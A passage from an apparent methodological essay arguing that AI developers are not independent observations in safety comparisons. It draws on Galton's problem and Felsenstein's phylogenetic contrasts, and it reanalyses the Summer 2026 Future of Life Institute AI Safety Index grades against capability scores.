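| Effective number of clusters | Smallest detectable effect, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 24 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 14.1 |

The smallest detectable effect grows without limit as the effective number approaches one. In the European data it was between 0.70 and 2.13 percentage points, always more than the estimate of 0.47. For the three invented developers, the standard error of the slope with both developer and time effects was 0.82, so the smallest detectable slope would be about 4.4, nearly nine times the true slope of 0.5. Adding more models from the same developers would help only by lowering the standard error.

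### Related languages and related species

Other fields have faced the same problem for longer. Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022), in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, trace it to 1889, when Francis Galton pointed out that societies share customs because they inherited them or copied them from each other. Anthropologists now call this **Galton's problem**. In 1985, the biologist Joseph Felsenstein noted that closely related species resemble one another because they share ancestors, so tests that treat species as independent overstate the significance of their results.

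One comparison of languages looks much like a comparison of AI developers. Languages with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, plotted the two quantities and found a strong upward slope across the world's languages, but only weak slopes within each large region, some positive and some negative. Languages with few speakers and few sounds are concentrated in Oceania, Australia and the Americas. The number of independent comparisons is therefore closer to the number of regions than to the number of languages.

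Linguists have mostly responded by choosing their samples carefully, for example by including only one language from each family. Matthew Dryer tested for a pattern separately in five large regions and accepted it only if it appeared in all five. The AI equivalents are to keep one model per developer, or to repeat an analysis separately among American, Chinese, open-weight and closed developers. Macklin-Cordes and Round object that careful sampling discards most of the data and still does not produce independent observations, because some family ties are unknown and languages also borrow from their neighbours.

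Biologists instead keep all the species and change the statistics. Felsenstein's method first compares two sister species. Whatever they inherited from their common ancestor cancels out, so the difference reflects only what happened after they separated. The researcher then compares the average of that pair with their next closest relative, and so on down the tree. Four species give three independent differences, and the researcher scales each by the time it had to arise.

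A family tree of AI models might serve the same purpose. It would work best for the many open-weight models that organisations have built from a few base models. If two companies each continue training the same Llama model, the difference between their results reflects only what the companies did, and researchers using the tree would count Llama's own strengths and weaknesses once.

A tree would help much less for the leading developers. Developers of closed models do not publish their models' ancestry, as the unexplained match between the Google and Writer models shows. A tree also cannot represent a distilled model's two parents, one that supplied its weights and one that supplied its training examples. Nor can it represent the techniques and data that pass between unrelated models, much as genes pass between bacteria. Species change slowly enough for biologists to assume a roughly steady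 rate, but a few weeks of further training can greatly change how safe a model is. Most leading developers train their own base models from scratch, so a tree would place their models in separate families and imply that they are independent, even though Kim and colleagues found errors shared between companies.

A table of measured similarities may be more useful than a tree. The compression method that Tieman and Markou used needs only the models' answers, and an analyst could assume that more similar models have more correlated residuals. The similarities should come from different tests than the safety scores do. Otherwise, the analyst would be using the safety scores to decide which safety scores count as independent.

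### When the sample includes nearly every developer

The usual standard error assumes that the data are a random sample from a larger population. There are perhaps a dozen leading AI developers, and most comparisons include nearly all of them, so it is unclear what a standard error means here.

Dependence between developers matters little for a purely descriptive question, such as whether the more capable leading developers had higher safety scores in mid-2026. There is no sampling error if the table includes all the leading developers. When a random sample covers n out of N developers, statisticians multiply the standard error by √(1 − n/N), which is 0.5 for nine developers out of twelve and zero for all twelve. Some uncertainty remains even then, because different test prompts or a different judge would have given different scores.

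Causal questions remain uncertain even with data on every unit in a population, as the economists Alberto Abadie, Susan Athey, Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge pointed out in 2020. We see how safe Meta's models are at their present capability, but not how safe they would have been at a higher one. For causal questions, the standard error measures how much the estimate would change if chance had distributed capability differently among the same developers, for example if another company had received its chips first. The economists also showed that the usual formula tends to overstate this uncertainty when a sample covers much of the population.

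This correction does not necessarily offset the dependence between developers. That dependence makes the usual formula understate the uncertainty, and the two errors may differ in size. The causal interpretation also requires an explanation of how developers came to have their capability, which was not assigned at random.

When we make predictions, the standard error again has its ordinary interpretation. If we want to know whether next year's more capable developers will be safer, this year's developers are a small sample of what could happen, and shared influences matter in full. Many people consult comparisons of AI developers to make such predictions, so leaving out the standard error because the table is complete would be a mistake.

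### The AI Safety Index as nine observations

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard is a good test of these ideas because it ranks companies directly. The seven experts graded each company in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where A is 4.0 and F is 0. The last column below shows each company's best score on Epoch AI's capability index among models released by the start of August.

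| Company | Safety Index score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Best capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | about 154 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | about 154 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | 156.4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | about 154 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | about 154 |
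| Mistral | 0.33 | F | – | – |

Among the seven companies with data on both, the Pearson correlation between capability and the safety score is about 0.77. If the companies were independent observations, a correlation of about 0.75 would be enough for significance at the 5% level, so a reader could report that more capable companies have better safety practices.

The positive correlation depends on including Anthropic or OpenAI. It is 0.60 without Anthropic and 0.71 without OpenAI, but about −0.2 without both. The usual check of leaving out one company at a time misses this dependence because the other company is still in the data. These are also the two developers with a common origin, so it is doubtful that they count as two separate confirmations.

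The three Chinese companies that the institute has graded also form a group. The institute says their ratings largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment rather than their own leadership on safety. An analyst who treats them as three observations of how companies choose to behave is partly counting the effect of the same regulations three times. If the scores of all nine companies correlated at 0.3, they would count as about 2.6 independent scores.

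The 54 grades across the six domains provide about as much evidence as ten independent grades. When the grades are converted to numbers and each domain's average is subtracted, a company's grades in different domains have a correlation of about 0.83, which gives a design effect of 1 + 5 × 0.83, or 5.2. Some of this consistency is real, because a well-run company may do well in every domain. But the same seven people graded all six domains, and a good impression in one could have raised a company's grades in others. Also, a third of the grades are F, which hides any differences between the companies at the bottom.

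Readers cannot calculate whether Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI is larger than chance would produce, because that depends on how much the experts disagreed and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The seven experts also read the same evidence, so their judgments are not independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, their average grade would be as precise as the average of 2.5 independent experts.

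Of the eight companies in both editions, four received a lower grade than in winter 2025, one received a higher grade, and three stayed the same. The institute added two indicators to this edition, one on major safety incidents and one on military use, and the experts flagged military use as a growing problem at several companies. The new indicators affect all companies at once, so they could have lowered several grades even if the companies had changed nothing. The lower grades therefore don't establish that safety practices are getting worse across the industry.
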